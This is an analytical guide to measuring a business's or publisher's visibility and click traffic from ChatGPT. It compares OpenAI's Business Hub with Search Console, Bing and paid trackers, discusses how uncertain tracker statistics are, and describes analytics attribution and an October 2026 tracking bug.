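### An example: 690 mentions and 24 clicks

Rijo reported a dashboard with 690 mentions and 24 website clicks over 28 days. That works out to about 25 mentions and just under one click a day, or about 3.5 clicks for every 100 mentions.

It isn't clear whether the figures of 690 and 24 come from a demonstration or a real account. Everything-PR distinguishes an example OpenAI published from the first live dashboards, which users shared on launch day and which had much lower click rates. If the figures come from OpenAI's example, real businesses had click rates below 3.5 percent. If they come from a live account, they describe one business in the first days of a beta. Either way, other companies shouldn't expect to reach 3.5 percent.

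The ratio is also not a click-through rate unless every mention included a link. A click-through rate is the number of clicks divided by the number of times someone could have clicked. Suppose only 240 of the 690 mentions included a link to the business's website. The 24 clicks would then give a click-through rate of 10%, rather than 3.5%.

The ratio could also overstate the click-through rate. If the Hub counts clicks from the business's profile, and eight of the 24 came from there, only 16 came from answers and the ratio would drop to 2.3 per 100 mentions. For a publisher, some clicks might come from citations that weren't counted as mentions. The true click-through rate could be well above or below 3.5%, and the two totals aren't enough to tell which.

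Tracking its own ratio over time helps a business avoid these problems only if the mix of answers stays the same. If ChatGPT starts naming Harrow in many more answers without linking to it, and the Hub counts those names, mentions could double to 1,380 while clicks stay at 24. The ratio would halve to 1.7, although Harrow had lost no visitors and more people had heard of it. It is better to watch mentions and clicks separately. A number as small as 24 can also change by several from one month to the next by chance.

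The 3.5 is also not comparable with the 2% in the confidential publisher report. The 2% is for one page and counts each conversation once, while the Hub covers a whole business and may count each answer. A publisher that compared them could mistake this difference in method for a near doubling of click rates in a year.

### How it compares with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI's own advertising reports

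Search Console doesn't have this problem with the ratio, because Google counts an impression when a link to the site appears in its results. Everyone who could see the link could have clicked it, so clicks divided by impressions is a true click-through rate.

| | Business Hub | Google Search Console | Bing's AI Performance report, at launch | ChatGPT's Ads Manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Appearances** | Mentions of the business | Links to the site in Google Search | Citations of the site in Microsoft's AI answers | Ads shown |
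| **Clicks** | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| **What people asked** | Top five topics | Queries, except rare ones | A sample of the phrases the AI used to find pages | Not reported |
| **Breakdowns** | None reported | Page, country and device | Page | Campaign, ad group, ad, device, country and platform |

Search Console also keeps up to 16 months of data, which owners can export or collect through an API. This lets a publisher compare this December with last December. Publishers won't be able to make the same comparison with the Hub until late 2027, and only if they have saved the numbers.

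Google's reporting is much weaker for its own AI answers. AI Overviews are summaries that Google generates and places among its search results, with links to some of the pages it used. In October, Map Observer's *Google AI Overviews Link Data* (2026) reported that Google had changed these links to send sites more traffic, but that publishers still couldn't separate AI-answer traffic from other traffic in Search Console. A publisher whose clicks rose after the change couldn't tell directly whether the new links caused the increase.

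In early December, Forrester included Google among the companies reporting AI visibility, so publishers may want to check whether their Search Console accounts have gained a separate AI report since October. If they haven't, OpenAI's dashboard gives a separate click total for an AI service and Search Console doesn't. The Layover could learn from OpenAI's dashboard that ChatGPT had produced 300 clicks in four weeks, but it couldn't get the same figure for AI Overviews if Google had combined those clicks with clicks on ordinary results.

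Microsoft took almost the opposite approach to OpenAI when it launched the AI Performance report in Bing Webmaster Tools in February 2026. The report showed how often Microsoft's AI services cited a site, which pages they cited, and some of the phrases they had searched for, but it didn't show clicks. An editor at The Layover could use it to find the eight-year-old review that Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, kept citing, but would need the magazine's own analytics to see whether anyone had visited.

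Microsoft's page counts help an editor decide which article to update, while OpenAI's click total is more useful to a manager who wants to know how many readers ChatGPT sends. Neither number can substitute for the other, because people use Copilot and ChatGPT for different things and the two services may tend to cite different sources.

OpenAI gives advertisers far more detail. According to its help page *Measure Results*, Ads Manager shows impressions, clicks, spending and click-through rate for each campaign, ad group and ad. Advertisers can break down the results by device, country and platform, and download daily figures as a spreadsheet. Impressions and clicks usually update about every 15 minutes.

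If an advertiser sets up conversion tracking on its website, Ads Manager can also report how many sales or sign-ups OpenAI attributes to its ads. Advertisers choose whether to credit a click for seven, 14 or 30 days. They can also credit an ad that someone saw but didn't click, if the person bought something within a day. This last option addresses whether an appearance without a click had any effect, which the Hub leaves open, but it deserves some scepticism because many of those people may have been about to buy anyway.

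OpenAI clearly has the technical means to count clicks by country and offer downloads, but it might not be able to add these features to the Hub right away. Ads are easy to track because each advertiser gives OpenAI a fixed list of them, so OpenAI can tell which ad appeared and where its link led. Mentions in ordinary answers are harder to count because an answer might name a company in passing, misspell its name or confuse it with another company of the same name. This difficulty may partly explain why the definition of a mention is so loose.

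A company that both advertises and has a profile should keep the two sets of figures separate, because the sum of ad impressions and mentions has no clear meaning. It should also check whether the Hub's total includes clicks on its ads, for example by pausing the ads for two weeks and seeing how far the total drops. If it falls by roughly the number of ad clicks that Ads Manager had been reporting, the Hub is probably including them.

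### Is this a "search console moment"?

Digiday reported the claim that the Hub is an early "search console moment" for publishers. Schwartz had compared the tool to Search Console and Bing Webmaster Tools as soon as the first screenshot appeared, and Sterling later called it a light version of Search Console.

The best argument for the claim is that OpenAI counts what happens in real conversations, including questions no marketer would have thought to test, whereas outside trackers estimate visibility from prompts they choose themselves. Rijo reported that even Kaziukėnas, who warned before the launch that the charts wouldn't show why the numbers moved, expected them to provide accurate first-party data.

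Clicks make the case stronger, and Schwartz's enthusiasm for them was reasonable. OpenAI could have published only mentions, which are more numerous and more flattering. A publisher that sees thousands of mentions and a handful of clicks learns how little traffic it gets in return for its work, and may want to raise this the next time it negotiates with OpenAI.

The word "early" in the claim also matters, because Google's service began in 2005 as a way for site owners to submit lists of their pages, and much of its search data came later. Any beta would look poor next to today's Search Console. If OpenAI keeps developing the Hub, which began in November 2026, publishers may eventually use it every day.

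But site owners value Search Console mainly because it helps them decide what to do, and the Hub is weak at this. Sterling calls its data "pretty thin", which seems right. Suppose Harrow's mentions fall from 900 to 600 in four weeks. People may have lost interest in luggage after the holidays, ChatGPT may have started to recommend a competitor, or OpenAI may have changed the model or the way it counts mentions. Harrow would respond differently to each, but the dashboard gives it almost no help in choosing a response.

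In Search Console, Harrow could make a good start within minutes. If it still ranked third for its main queries but had fewer impressions, fewer people were probably searching. If it had slipped from third to ninth, other sites had overtaken it, and it should look at what they had published. The Hub has no equivalent of a position in the results. It also doesn't show how many conversations about suitcases left Harrow out, so the company can't work out what share of them mention it.

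Publishers have another reason to be disappointed, because OpenAI designed the Hub around businesses, while publishers think in terms of articles. The Layover's editors would gain more from a list of the 50 pages ChatGPT cites most than from a total for the whole magazine, because they could update those pages, link them to related ones or offer a newsletter to readers who arrive there.

Glenn Gabe's 2025 proposal for an "AI Search Console" was closer to what publishers need. He would count an impression for The Layover each time ChatGPT relied on its suitcase review, even if the answer didn't name the magazine. OpenAI's mentions count how often a business appears, which suits Harrow much better.

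The released version is slightly closer to Gabe's idea than the one Rijo assessed on November 6, because it adds discovery topics, which OpenAI derives from conversations that cite the website. OpenAI must therefore track those citations, but it doesn't report how many there are or which pages are cited.

The claim is premature for publishers. The Hub is worth checking for its click total and an occasional unexpected topic, but editors can't yet use it to guide their work as they do Search Console. Adding citation and click counts for each page would help most. OpenAI was already giving a few publishers similar figures in 2025, so publishers have good grounds to ask for them.

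## What paid visibility trackers add

Unlike Business Hub, a paid visibility tracker can show a company which questions lead ChatGPT to name it, which rivals appear and how the answers describe them. But a tracker's percentages are much less precise than they look on a dashboard, and much of the research on trackers comes from companies that sell them.

### How a tracker produces its numbers

*Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (Kumar, 2026) describes the method of one tracker, Ranqo, where Kumar works. Other vendors follow roughly the same steps but differ in details that change the results.

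**Choosing prompts.** Ranqo gives a language model the brand's product category, keywords and location, and the model writes questions that a customer might ask. By default, these leave out the brand's name. A question that includes it, such as "Is Harrow a good brand?", makes a mention almost certain. "Which carry-on will survive a lot of flights?" tests whether ChatGPT mentions Harrow without being given the name. *How to Monitor Brand Mentions in ChatGPT* (Linehan, 2026) recommends three to five phrasings of each question, so the result depends less on the wording of any one. Linehan works for Ahrefs, which sells a tracker.

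Some trackers send prompts using software that opens ChatGPT's website, enters the prompt and copies the answer. Others use OpenAI's API, a paid service that lets programmers send prompts directly to OpenAI's models. Ranqo uses the API. Searchable, another vendor, collects about 2% of its ChatGPT data through the API and the rest from the website.

Buyers should also ask how often the tracker lets ChatGPT search the web. Ranqo allows this only once a week for each brand, to control costs. In between, the model answers from its training alone, so a page that Harrow published yesterday can't affect the result.

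**Detecting names and links.** The tracker searches each answer for the brand and its rivals and lists the pages cited. Trackers usually count a mention whenever the name appears, with or without a link; OpenAI may count differently. Simple text matching can greatly overcount mentions of a magazine called The Layover, since almost any answer about connecting flights contains the word "layover". Reading 20 or 30 of the counted answers will quickly reveal such errors.

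The mention rate is the share of answers that name the brand. Share of voice is the brand's mentions divided by the total mentions of the brand and its rivals. Suppose a tracker collects 100 answers, and the brand Harrow appears in 40, one rival in 70 and another in 50. Harrow's mention rate is 40%, and its share of voice is 40 out of 160, or 25%. If the tracker adds a third rival that appears in 40 answers, Harrow's share of voice drops to 20%, even though ChatGPT's answers haven't changed. A company should therefore keep the same list of rivals when comparing months.

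Many trackers also combine several AI services into one score. ChatGPT makes up 30% of Ranqo's score when a brand tracks all five services. Anyone comparing a tracker with Business Hub needs the tracker's separate ChatGPT figure.

### Panels of users' browsing data

Some companies buy clickstream data, which records the pages people visit, from the makers of browser extensions. Digiday reported that Semrush and Similarweb remove personal details from users' prompts and group them into topics. Semrush then estimates each topic's popularity by scaling up from its panel.

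A panel can therefore estimate demand, which a set of invented prompts can't. But people who install these extensions may not be typical ChatGPT users, and a desktop browser extension can't record what they ask in the mobile app. Demand is also hard to measure for topics that few people ask about. If 20 people in a panel ask about carry-on luggage in a month, the underlying monthly average could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 31.

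Grouping also hides the wording. Eugene Levin, Semrush's president, told Digiday there was "no value" in checking one prompt because everyone asks differently. That is a fair criticism of tracking a single prompt, but an editor who wants to know why ChatGPT keeps citing an outdated review still needs to read some of the answers.

| Question | Prompt tracker | Browsing panel | Business Hub |
|---|---|---|---|
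| Which questions bring up the brand? | Yes, among the prompts it sends | Broad topics | Top five topics for citations of the website |
| Which rivals appear? | Yes | Yes, as an estimate | No |
| How do answers describe the brand? | Yes | Depends on the vendor | No |
| How often did it happen among real users? | No | Estimate | Yes, by OpenAI's count |
| How many people clicked? | No | Estimate | Total clicks, not people |

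If a tracker finds Harrow in 80% of answers to a question that three people ask each month, the result is accurate but almost useless.

### How well OpenAI's API matches ChatGPT

An API-based tracker is useful only if the API gives roughly the same answers as ChatGPT. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026), which Southern (2026) covered on October 18 in *OpenAI's API Only Partly Matched ChatGPT's Citations, Paper Finds*. The researchers took 80 questions that people had asked AI search tools, half in English and half in Chinese, and ran each one 20 times on ChatGPT's website and 20 times through the API with web search on, using comparable models. They also collected up to five pages of Google results for each question.

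They did this for two models, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant. The table shows the average share of ChatGPT's cited sources that each substitute found for GPT-5.5 Instant.

| Substitute for ChatGPT | Cited sites found | Exact cited pages found |
|---|---|---|
| Pages the API cited | 23.9% | 13.0% |
| All pages the API listed as sources | 38.1% | 22.5% |
| Google results | 22.8% | 6.4% |
| Google results and all API sources together | 48.7% | 26.2% |

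A tracker that relied on the API's citations would therefore have missed about three-quarters of the sites ChatGPT cited and 87% of the exact pages. It would also have reported many that ChatGPT didn't cite, because on average ChatGPT cited only 40.5% of the sites and 23.3% of the pages that the API cited. If an API-based tracker reports that ChatGPT relies on a particular review, an editor at The Layover should check on ChatGPT's website before spending a day updating the review.

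The API doesn't explain all of this mismatch, because ChatGPT's own sources vary so much. With GPT-5.5, 44.5% of the pages ChatGPT considered for a question appeared in only one of the 20 runs. A second batch of 20 runs on the website would probably have missed many pages from the first batch too. Jiang and colleagues also counted some supporting pages that ChatGPT doesn't display separately, so the rates for visible links could differ.

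Other researchers have found similar gaps. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, put 401 multiple-choice questions on safety and social bias to ChatGPT's website and the matching API model. The two often relied on different sources, even when they chose the same answer. Few marketers track questions in this format or on these topics, though.

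The choice of API model can make the problem much worse. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health, included gpt-5.4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models. The model searched the web in only half of its 380 requests and cited 31 different sites in the whole audit, while ChatGPT cited 641 in its English answers alone. A health publisher could be one of ChatGPT's regular sources and never appear in a tracker that used the smaller model to save money.

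Collecting answers from the website avoids these differences but has other problems. ChatGPT switched two of Jiang and colleagues' sessions to a fallback model after 14 and 16 successful runs, so a tracker that sends many prompts could measure a different model without its operator noticing. A tracker's account also lacks the saved memories and past chats that can affect a real customer's answers.

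### How much answers vary between runs

Rand Fishkin of SparkToro, an audience research company, and Patrick O'Donnell of Gumshoe.ai, which sells a tracker, tested how often AI tools repeat their recommendations. In November and December 2025, hundreds of volunteers ran 12 prompts a total of 2,961 times on ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search features. ChatGPT and Google each gave the same list of brands less than 1% of the time, and in the same order less than 0.1% of the time, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query*.

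ChatGPT is less erratic for any one brand than those figures suggest. If an answer names eight suitcase makers, replacing the eighth produces a different list, but Harrow may be in both. The finding is a better argument against reporting a position, such as "third in ChatGPT", than against reporting how often a brand appears. Fishkin had expected to find tracking pointless, but he came to much the same view.

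In *Don't Measure Once*, Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) measured how much two answers to the same prompt overlapped. They ran 32 German-language prompts up to ten times each in March 2026 and compared answers collected within 24 hours. For ChatGPT, the overlap in cited sources averaged 0.23 on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), about the score for two answers that each cite five sources and share two. Brands overlapped more, at 0.44, close to the score for two lists of five brands with three in common.

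This suggests that a tracker can measure Harrow's presence more reliably than The Layover's, because Harrow cares mostly about being named and The Layover about being cited. ChatGPT cited no sources in 57.8% of Schulte and colleagues' runs, so The Layover would need to collect more than two answers, on average, for each one that cites a source.

Part of the variation comes from the search systems ChatGPT uses. Search Engine Land reported a test of 1,000 prompts, each run up to ten times. The main search source changed between runs for 11.6% of prompts, and when it did, the overlap in cited pages dropped from 0.27 to 0.15.

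In contrast, Kumar found that brand mentions are "mostly deterministic", meaning that repeating a prompt rarely changes whether an AI service mentions a brand. The data came from more than 100 brands on Ranqo, including household names such as Nike that AI services mention in most relevant answers. Ranqo also leaves ChatGPT's web search off for most of the week, which might make its results steadier. Mentions are probably stable for very famous and very obscure brands, but much less so for brands in between, such as Harrow.

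### What 4 out of 10 means

Suppose a tracker sends ChatGPT the same prompt about durable suitcases ten times, and the brand Harrow appears in four answers. The dashboard shows 40%, but four out of ten would also be unsurprising if ChatGPT named Harrow in 25% or 60% of answers over the long run.

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of long-run rates that fit the result reasonably well. For four out of ten it runs from about 17% to 69%, using the Wilson method, a standard formula for percentages from small samples. More runs narrow it:

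| Runs | Runs that name Harrow | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 17% to 69% |
| 40 | 16 | 26% to 55% |
| 100 | 40 | 31% to 50% |
| 400 | 160 | 35% to 45% |
| 1,000 | 400 | 37% to 43% |

Halving the width of the uncertainty range takes roughly four times as many runs. With ten runs a week, Harrow could go from four mentions to six by chance, and the dashboard would show 50% growth. Harrow also couldn't conclude from its four mentions that a rival with six out of ten was ahead.

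Schulte and colleagues recommend running each prompt at least seven times a day for brands and eight for sources, because the typical error in their estimates fell below ten percentage points with that many runs. That is too few for Harrow. At a true rate of 40%, the typical error after seven runs is about 19 points, and it takes about 24 runs to bring it down to ten. They probably needed fewer runs because ChatGPT named many of the brands in their data nearly always or almost never, and those rates are easier to measure. Their advice to combine two to four weeks of results is more useful for Harrow, since seven runs a day for four weeks makes 196 runs.

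Publishers face the same uncertainty in citation shares. Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, collected answers from OpenAI's search to 200 queries about running gear. Tom's Guide received about 9.5% of all citations (95% interval 5.5% to 12.5%) and Runner's World about 6% (4% to 8%). Because the intervals overlap, Sielinski concluded that Tom's Guide's lead could be noise. Sielinski works for IQRush, an AI visibility company.

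That conclusion may be too cautious, because two intervals can overlap even when the difference is real. Sielinski also ran the running-gear queries every ten minutes for about four hours, and Tom's Guide remained the most-cited site, so it probably does lead on those 200 queries. Repeating the same queries can't show whether it would lead on a different 200.

### Why more runs can't fix a poor set of prompts

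Suppose a fifth of real conversations about suitcases concern durability, and ChatGPT names the brand Harrow in 40% of them. The rest concern price, weight and style, and it names Harrow in only 5% of those. Harrow therefore appears in 12% of all suitcase conversations. A tracker that runs only durability prompts will show a figure close to 40%. Running those prompts a million times will shrink the margin of error, but the figure will stay near 40%.

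Nobody outside OpenAI knows the right mix of questions to track, and people word them in very different ways. When Fishkin and O'Donnell asked 142 people to write a prompt about headphones for a relative who travels, almost no two prompts looked alike. But Bose, Sony, Sennheiser and Apple each appeared in 55% to 77% of the 994 answers. For leading brands in a well-known category, a reasonably varied set of prompts may be good enough. It may be less reliable for smaller brands, which may appear only when a question mentions the one thing they are known for.

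For the same reason, it is usually better to pay for more prompts than for more runs of each. As an extreme case, suppose ChatGPT always names Harrow for 40% of possible prompts and never for the rest. Running ten prompts ten times each would produce 100 answers, but the last nine runs of each prompt would add nothing, so the result would be as uncertain as 4 out of 10, a range of 17% to 69%. Running 100 different prompts once each would narrow the range to 31% to 50%, provided they were a fair sample of what people ask.

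The tracker can also show a false trend when OpenAI changes ChatGPT. Searchable found that after a change on August 8, 2026, the average number of pages ChatGPT listed as consulted for each answer rose from 11.6 to 22.5, while the brand mention rate in Searchable's data fell from 40.5% to 37.6%. A company that had just rewritten its product pages might have blamed the new text for the drop. If rivals' mention rates also fall, that is a sign that the cause is ChatGPT or the tracker.

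### Why trackers' lists of publishers disagree

Digiday's *AI surfacing is messy* compared three companies' lists of the news and media sites most visible in AI answers in early 2026. Reuters was the only publisher on all three. Similarweb put Reuters, The Guardian and AP News at the top, while Profound, a tracker company, included Forbes, NerdWallet and TechRadar.

The companies measured different things. Buzzstream, which sells software for digital publicity, counted links to publishers' sites in answers to 3,600 prompts across ten industries. Similarweb counted how often answers named a publisher or used it as a source, and drew on users' browsing data in the news category. They also covered different AI services. Buzzstream included Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, while Similarweb included Copilot and Perplexity.

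Visibility results depend heavily on the choice of prompts. Buzzstream found that news publishers appeared most often for questions that called for a judgement, such as whether Sony is better than Bose, and least often for questions about a single brand. A prompt list built on product comparisons will therefore favour publishers with many reviews. The Layover could rank highly for those prompts and be missing for prompts about travel news, and both results could be correct.

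A publisher that quotes a ranking, for instance to advertisers, should say which company made it, what it counted and which AI services it covered. High visibility doesn't guarantee visits. Reuters came first in Similarweb's visibility index but ninth for traffic from AI chatbots.

Vendors and consultants are fairly open about these limits. Adelle Kehoe of Similarweb has called the data "very directional", meaning it can suggest whether visibility is rising or falling but not its exact level. In October 2025, Lily Ray of the marketing agency Amsive called the methodology "always going to be questionable right now", according to Digiday's *Dow Jones, Business Insider and other publishers on AI-driven search* (2026). The Hub has since given companies an independent figure to compare with a tracker's, but only for their own business.

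### When to pay for a tracker

Business Hub is enough for companies that mainly want to know whether ChatGPT is sending them more visitors, and for those that wouldn't act on a paid tracker's data. The second group probably includes most local newspapers and small shops.

Such a company can still check its visibility by hand a few times a year. Linehan suggests logging out and using a private browser window, so that earlier chats don't affect the answers. Asking 20 questions five times each would give 100 answers, enough to notice a wrong price or a rival that keeps appearing. Saving the full answers also helps, because the wording is often more useful than the number of mentions.

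A tracker is more likely to be worth its price for a company like Harrow, with customers who ask ChatGPT to compare products and staff who can respond to what the tracker finds. If ChatGPT keeps recommending a rival for its longer warranty, Harrow can improve its own warranty or advertise it better. A publisher has good reason to pay if it wants to find the pages ChatGPT cites on its most valuable subjects, or to measure citations before and after changing those pages. The Layover could subscribe for one month before committing to a year.

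Before paying, a buyer should ask whether the tracker uses ChatGPT's website or the API, which model it uses, how often web search is on, and how many answers each percentage is based on. Most importantly, the buyer should ask for the full answers. Without them, The Layover couldn't tell that the tracker was counting every mention of an airport layover.

### Using discovery topics to choose prompts

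The Hub's discovery topics are a good starting point for writing prompts because they come from real conversations. Suppose Harrow's top five topics include suitcase durability and cabin size limits. Harrow could write four questions on each topic and phrase each question three ways, for 60 prompts. Most should leave out Harrow's name. Running each prompt five times a month would produce 300 answers.

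These prompts will probably make Harrow look more visible than it is, because their topics come only from conversations that cited its website. Harrow should write a second group of prompts about products it sells that are missing from those topics, such as children's luggage. Customer emails and the queries in Google Search Console can provide ideas. Keeping the two groups' results separate would show where Harrow is already visible and where it could improve.

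If "carry-on luggage" is at the top of The Layover's topic list, a tracker that uses ChatGPT's website can show whether the answers cite the magazine's latest buying guide or its eight-year-old review. When a new topic appears in the Hub, the magazine should add prompts for it as a separate group and leave the old ones unchanged. Otherwise its mention rate could jump just because the prompts had changed.

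A fixed set of prompts also helps explain changes in the Hub. If Harrow's mentions fall from 900 to 600 while its rate in the tracker stays near 40%, the most likely explanation is that fewer people are asking about suitcases. If the rate also falls to 27%, ChatGPT has probably started leaving Harrow out of answers that once included it, and the saved answers will show which brands replaced it. With 300 answers a month, a fall that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but a fall from 40% to 37% could easily be.

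## Checking ChatGPT clicks against a site's own analytics

Business Hub's click total will usually be higher than the number of ChatGPT visits in a site's own analytics. OpenAI counts the click itself, while the site counts a visit only if the page loads, the analytics script runs and something still identifies ChatGPT as the source. A publisher that knows the usual size of this gap can tell when its tracking has broken. This check could have helped many sites in October 2026, when a change to ChatGPT's links made it look as if they had lost much of their ChatGPT traffic within days.

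### What happens after a click

If a reader clicks a link in ChatGPT to The Layover's suitcase review, the magazine's analytics can use two separate pieces of information to identify where the reader came from.

ChatGPT automatically adds the tag utm_source=chatgpt.com to the end of page addresses when it links to them from its search results, according to OpenAI's help page *Publishers and Developers*. UTM tags are a standard way to label links for analytics software. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Updates To Improve Tracking In Analytics With More UTM Parameters* (2025) reported that the links under "More" had no tag until June 2025. Glenn Gabe warned then that the change would make recorded ChatGPT traffic jump, so growth that month may not mean more readers.

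The other is the referrer, the address of the previous site, which the browser normally sends when it requests a new page. A site can stop this by marking its links "noreferrer". The tag still arrives because it is part of the new page's address.

Both the tag and the referrer can be lost before the page loads. If The Layover has moved the review, its server redirects the browser to the new address, and a badly configured redirect will drop the tag. A redirect through an intermediate page can also replace or remove the referrer, as Manick Bhan of the software company Search Atlas points out. On phones, the ChatGPT app may open the page in its own built-in browser, which often sends no referrer.

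The page then has to load and run the analytics script. An ad blocker may stop the script, or the reader may leave before it runs. If the reader refuses analytics cookies or ignores the consent banner, many sites record nothing. In each case, OpenAI can count a click that the site's analytics doesn't record.

Analytics software also groups activity into sessions. In Google Analytics, a session normally lasts until the visitor has been inactive for 30 minutes. Three clicks from one answer, a minute apart, would therefore usually count as one session.

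The site's number can instead be too high. If a reader copies the tagged address into a group chat, everyone who opens it there may count as a ChatGPT visitor. Google Analytics can also credit a return visit to an earlier source. If someone came from ChatGPT on Monday and typed the magazine's address on Friday, both visits might count as ChatGPT sessions.

### How Google Analytics chooses a channel

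Google Analytics sorts sessions into channels, such as Organic Search and Direct, by source (where the visit came from) and medium (the type of link or traffic). Google (2026) announced a new channel, AI Assistant, on May 13. It includes some visits from ChatGPT, but probably not most.

According to Google's *Default channel group*, a visit belongs in the AI Assistant channel if its medium is "ai-assistant", a value Google Analytics assigns when it recognizes an AI service as the referrer. But a UTM tag overrides the referrer, and ChatGPT's tag includes only a source. The medium stays blank and no channel rule matches, so Google Analytics puts the visit in the Unassigned channel.

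| What arrives with the visit | Source / medium | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| Referrer only | chatgpt.com / ai-assistant | AI Assistant |
| Tag, with or without a referrer | chatgpt.com / (not set) | Unassigned |
| Neither | (direct) / (none) | Direct |

Before May 13, visits with only a referrer went into the Referral channel as "chatgpt.com / referral", and Google hasn't moved them to the AI Assistant channel. A chart of the AI Assistant channel that starts in spring 2026 will therefore show growth from zero, even if the number of visits didn't increase.

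Clickport's *Why ChatGPT Traffic Shows as Direct in GA4 (2026)* (2026) suggests how many visits GA4's AI Assistant channel could miss. In both April and the autumn, 95% of the ChatGPT visits Clickport identified on its customers' websites had a tag without a medium. Clickport sells a rival to Google Analytics and relied on Google's written rules without testing them in an account. However, Search Engine Journal's *GA4's AI Assistant Channel Undercounts Your AI Traffic* (2026) describes a real account where ChatGPT visits were split between AI Assistant, Referral and Unassigned.

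The evidence isn't entirely consistent. Seer Interactive's *Your AI Traffic Is Hiding* lists visits from ChatGPT's citations under Referral, even though the links usually had tags. A publisher can find out how its own analytics classifies these visits by looking for all three rows.

### Setting up a ChatGPT report

In Google Analytics, a custom channel can bring these rows together. It should match the source and ignore the medium:

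1. Open Reports, then Traffic acquisition. Select "Session source / medium" and search the table for "chatgpt" to see how the visits are currently split.
2. Open Admin, then Data display, then Channel groups, and create a new group.
3. Add a channel named ChatGPT with the condition that the source contains "chatgpt.com".
4. Move it above Referral, so that it claims the visits first.
5. Save the group and select it in the Traffic acquisition report.

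The new channel also applies to past data, so The Layover could immediately see its ChatGPT visits from before May. The channel can't identify visits that arrived with neither a tag nor a referrer. Including openai.com as a source helps with older data, because ChatGPT's referrer used to be openai.com. Seer Interactive's *Marketing AI 101* shows how visits from openai.com dropped off when the referrer changed, which could look like a loss of readers.

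A company that advertises in ChatGPT should tag its ads with a medium such as "cpc" (cost per click) and put a separate channel for them above the ChatGPT channel. Otherwise the report will mix paid clicks with visits from ordinary answers.

Other analytics tools have their own rules for identifying ChatGPT visits. Piano Analytics, for example, used only the referrer until August 5, 2026, when it began reading the tag as well. Piano's *Why is ChatGPT not accurately detected as a source?* says the company doesn't reclassify earlier visits. So a publisher using Piano could see ChatGPT traffic rise in August even if no more people had clicked.

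The landing-page report, filtered to sessions from ChatGPT, shows which pages readers arrived on. Unlike Business Hub, it could show The Layover whether ChatGPT is sending people to its latest buying guide or to its eight-year-old review. Clickport notes that the report leaves UTM tags out of page addresses, so the filter has to use the session's source rather than the tags.

Landing pages can also help interpret Direct traffic. People type a magazine's home page address, but hardly anyone types the full address of an old suitcase review. If Direct sessions on that review double in a week, the extra visits probably came from links whose source wasn't recorded. Those links could be in emails or messaging apps as well as ChatGPT, so the increase is only a clue that ChatGPT sent the visitors.

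**Server logs** record the pages a web server sends, including those sent to people who block analytics scripts. Each line usually shows the time, the requested address with any tag, the referrer, and the user agent, which identifies the browser or bot. A site that uses a content delivery network, which stores copies of pages closer to readers, also needs that network's logs because many requests never reach the site's own server.

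OpenAI's automated visitors include GPTBot, which collects pages that OpenAI may use for training; OAI-SearchBot, which collects pages for ChatGPT's search; and ChatGPT-User, which opens pages while ChatGPT is answering someone. A request from ChatGPT-User may mean that someone asked a question, but it doesn't show that they clicked or even saw a link, so it should not count as a visit.

To count likely human visits, the site's developer can select page requests whose URL has ChatGPT's tag or whose referrer is chatgpt.com, then remove those three user agents and any other known bots. The developer also needs to exclude requests for images and scripts, since loading one page can trigger dozens of them. Anyone can copy a bot's name, so a suspicious burst of requests is worth checking against the IP addresses that OpenAI publishes for its crawlers.

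This won't remove every automated visit, because some AI agents use an ordinary browser to visit sites on someone's behalf. Seer Interactive (2026) described in July how agents that mimic human behaviour make visits harder to track. The logs can still help narrow down a problem. If they contain 900 tagged page requests and Google Analytics shows 600 ChatGPT sessions, most of the links are arriving with their tags, and the difference is more likely to result from blocked scripts, refused consent or several clicks in one session.

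### The October 2026 tracking failure

ChatGPT visits seemed to fall sharply on many sites in the second week of October. On October 14, Schwartz (2026) reported in *OpenAI Removes UTM Parameters From ChatGPT Results* that the UTM tags had disappeared, apparently with the release of GPT-6 a week earlier. He didn't know whether OpenAI had removed them on purpose.

Cedric Huesler of Adobe had found the likely cause. ChatGPT was opening links with a "noreferrer" instruction and had stopped adding its tag, so analytics software couldn't identify ChatGPT as the source and counted the visits as Direct. Clickport adds that the problem affected links in the text of answers, while links in the sources panel kept their tags. This would explain why ChatGPT traffic fell sharply in reports but didn't vanish.

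Huesler checked about 500 pages that had been getting at least 5% of their visits from ChatGPT. He compared October 9 to 13 with the week before:

| Measure on these pages | Change |
|---|---|
| Visits labelled ChatGPT | Down 31,000 a day |
| Visits labelled Direct | Up 26,000 a day |
| Visits from search | Down 7% |

The rise in Direct visits equaled about 84% of the fall in ChatGPT visits. Direct visits rose on two-thirds of the pages that lost ChatGPT traffic, compared with about half the week before. Search visits rose on only 45% of those pages, so the pages hadn't simply become more popular.

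The mix of visitors in Direct also changed. The share of its phone visitors who saw a consent banner, a sign that they were new to the site, rose from 36% to 44%. The share was 55% among ChatGPT visitors, so adding a large group of them to Direct would raise its share.

These figures make a tracking fault by far the best explanation for most of the fall, but they don't account for the other 5,000 visits a day. Some of that difference could be normal variation, since October 9 to 13 included a weekend and only three weekdays. Search visits had fallen by the same 7% elsewhere, which suggests the web was generally quieter.

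Sébastien Billard, a search consultant, told Schwartz and others that requests from ChatGPT-User had also dropped since October 9. Missing tags can't explain this, because a server identifies the bot by its user agent. GPT-6 may have changed how often ChatGPT opened pages while answering, at least on the sites he looked at. That could also have reduced the number of links people saw, so a small part of the drop in traffic may have been real.

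On October 15, Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Traffic Drop Appears To Be A Tracking Problem*, reported sharp falls in several analytics datasets and gave the same explanation for them. Clickport's account of that report adds that OpenAI confirmed the bug to an Adobe analyst on October 14 and a fix began to roll out the next day. On October 16, Dobler (2026), in *ChatGPT-Traffic*, described the bug as an error that had lasted a week.

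Clickport's own data covers the recovery. It compares daily ChatGPT visits with the average for September 25 to October 8:

| Period | Identified ChatGPT visits | Share that arrived with a referrer |
|---|---|---|
| September 25 to October 8 | Baseline | 33.1% |
| October 9 to 15 | 57% below baseline | 22.8% |
| October 16 to 21 | 24% above baseline | 4.8% |

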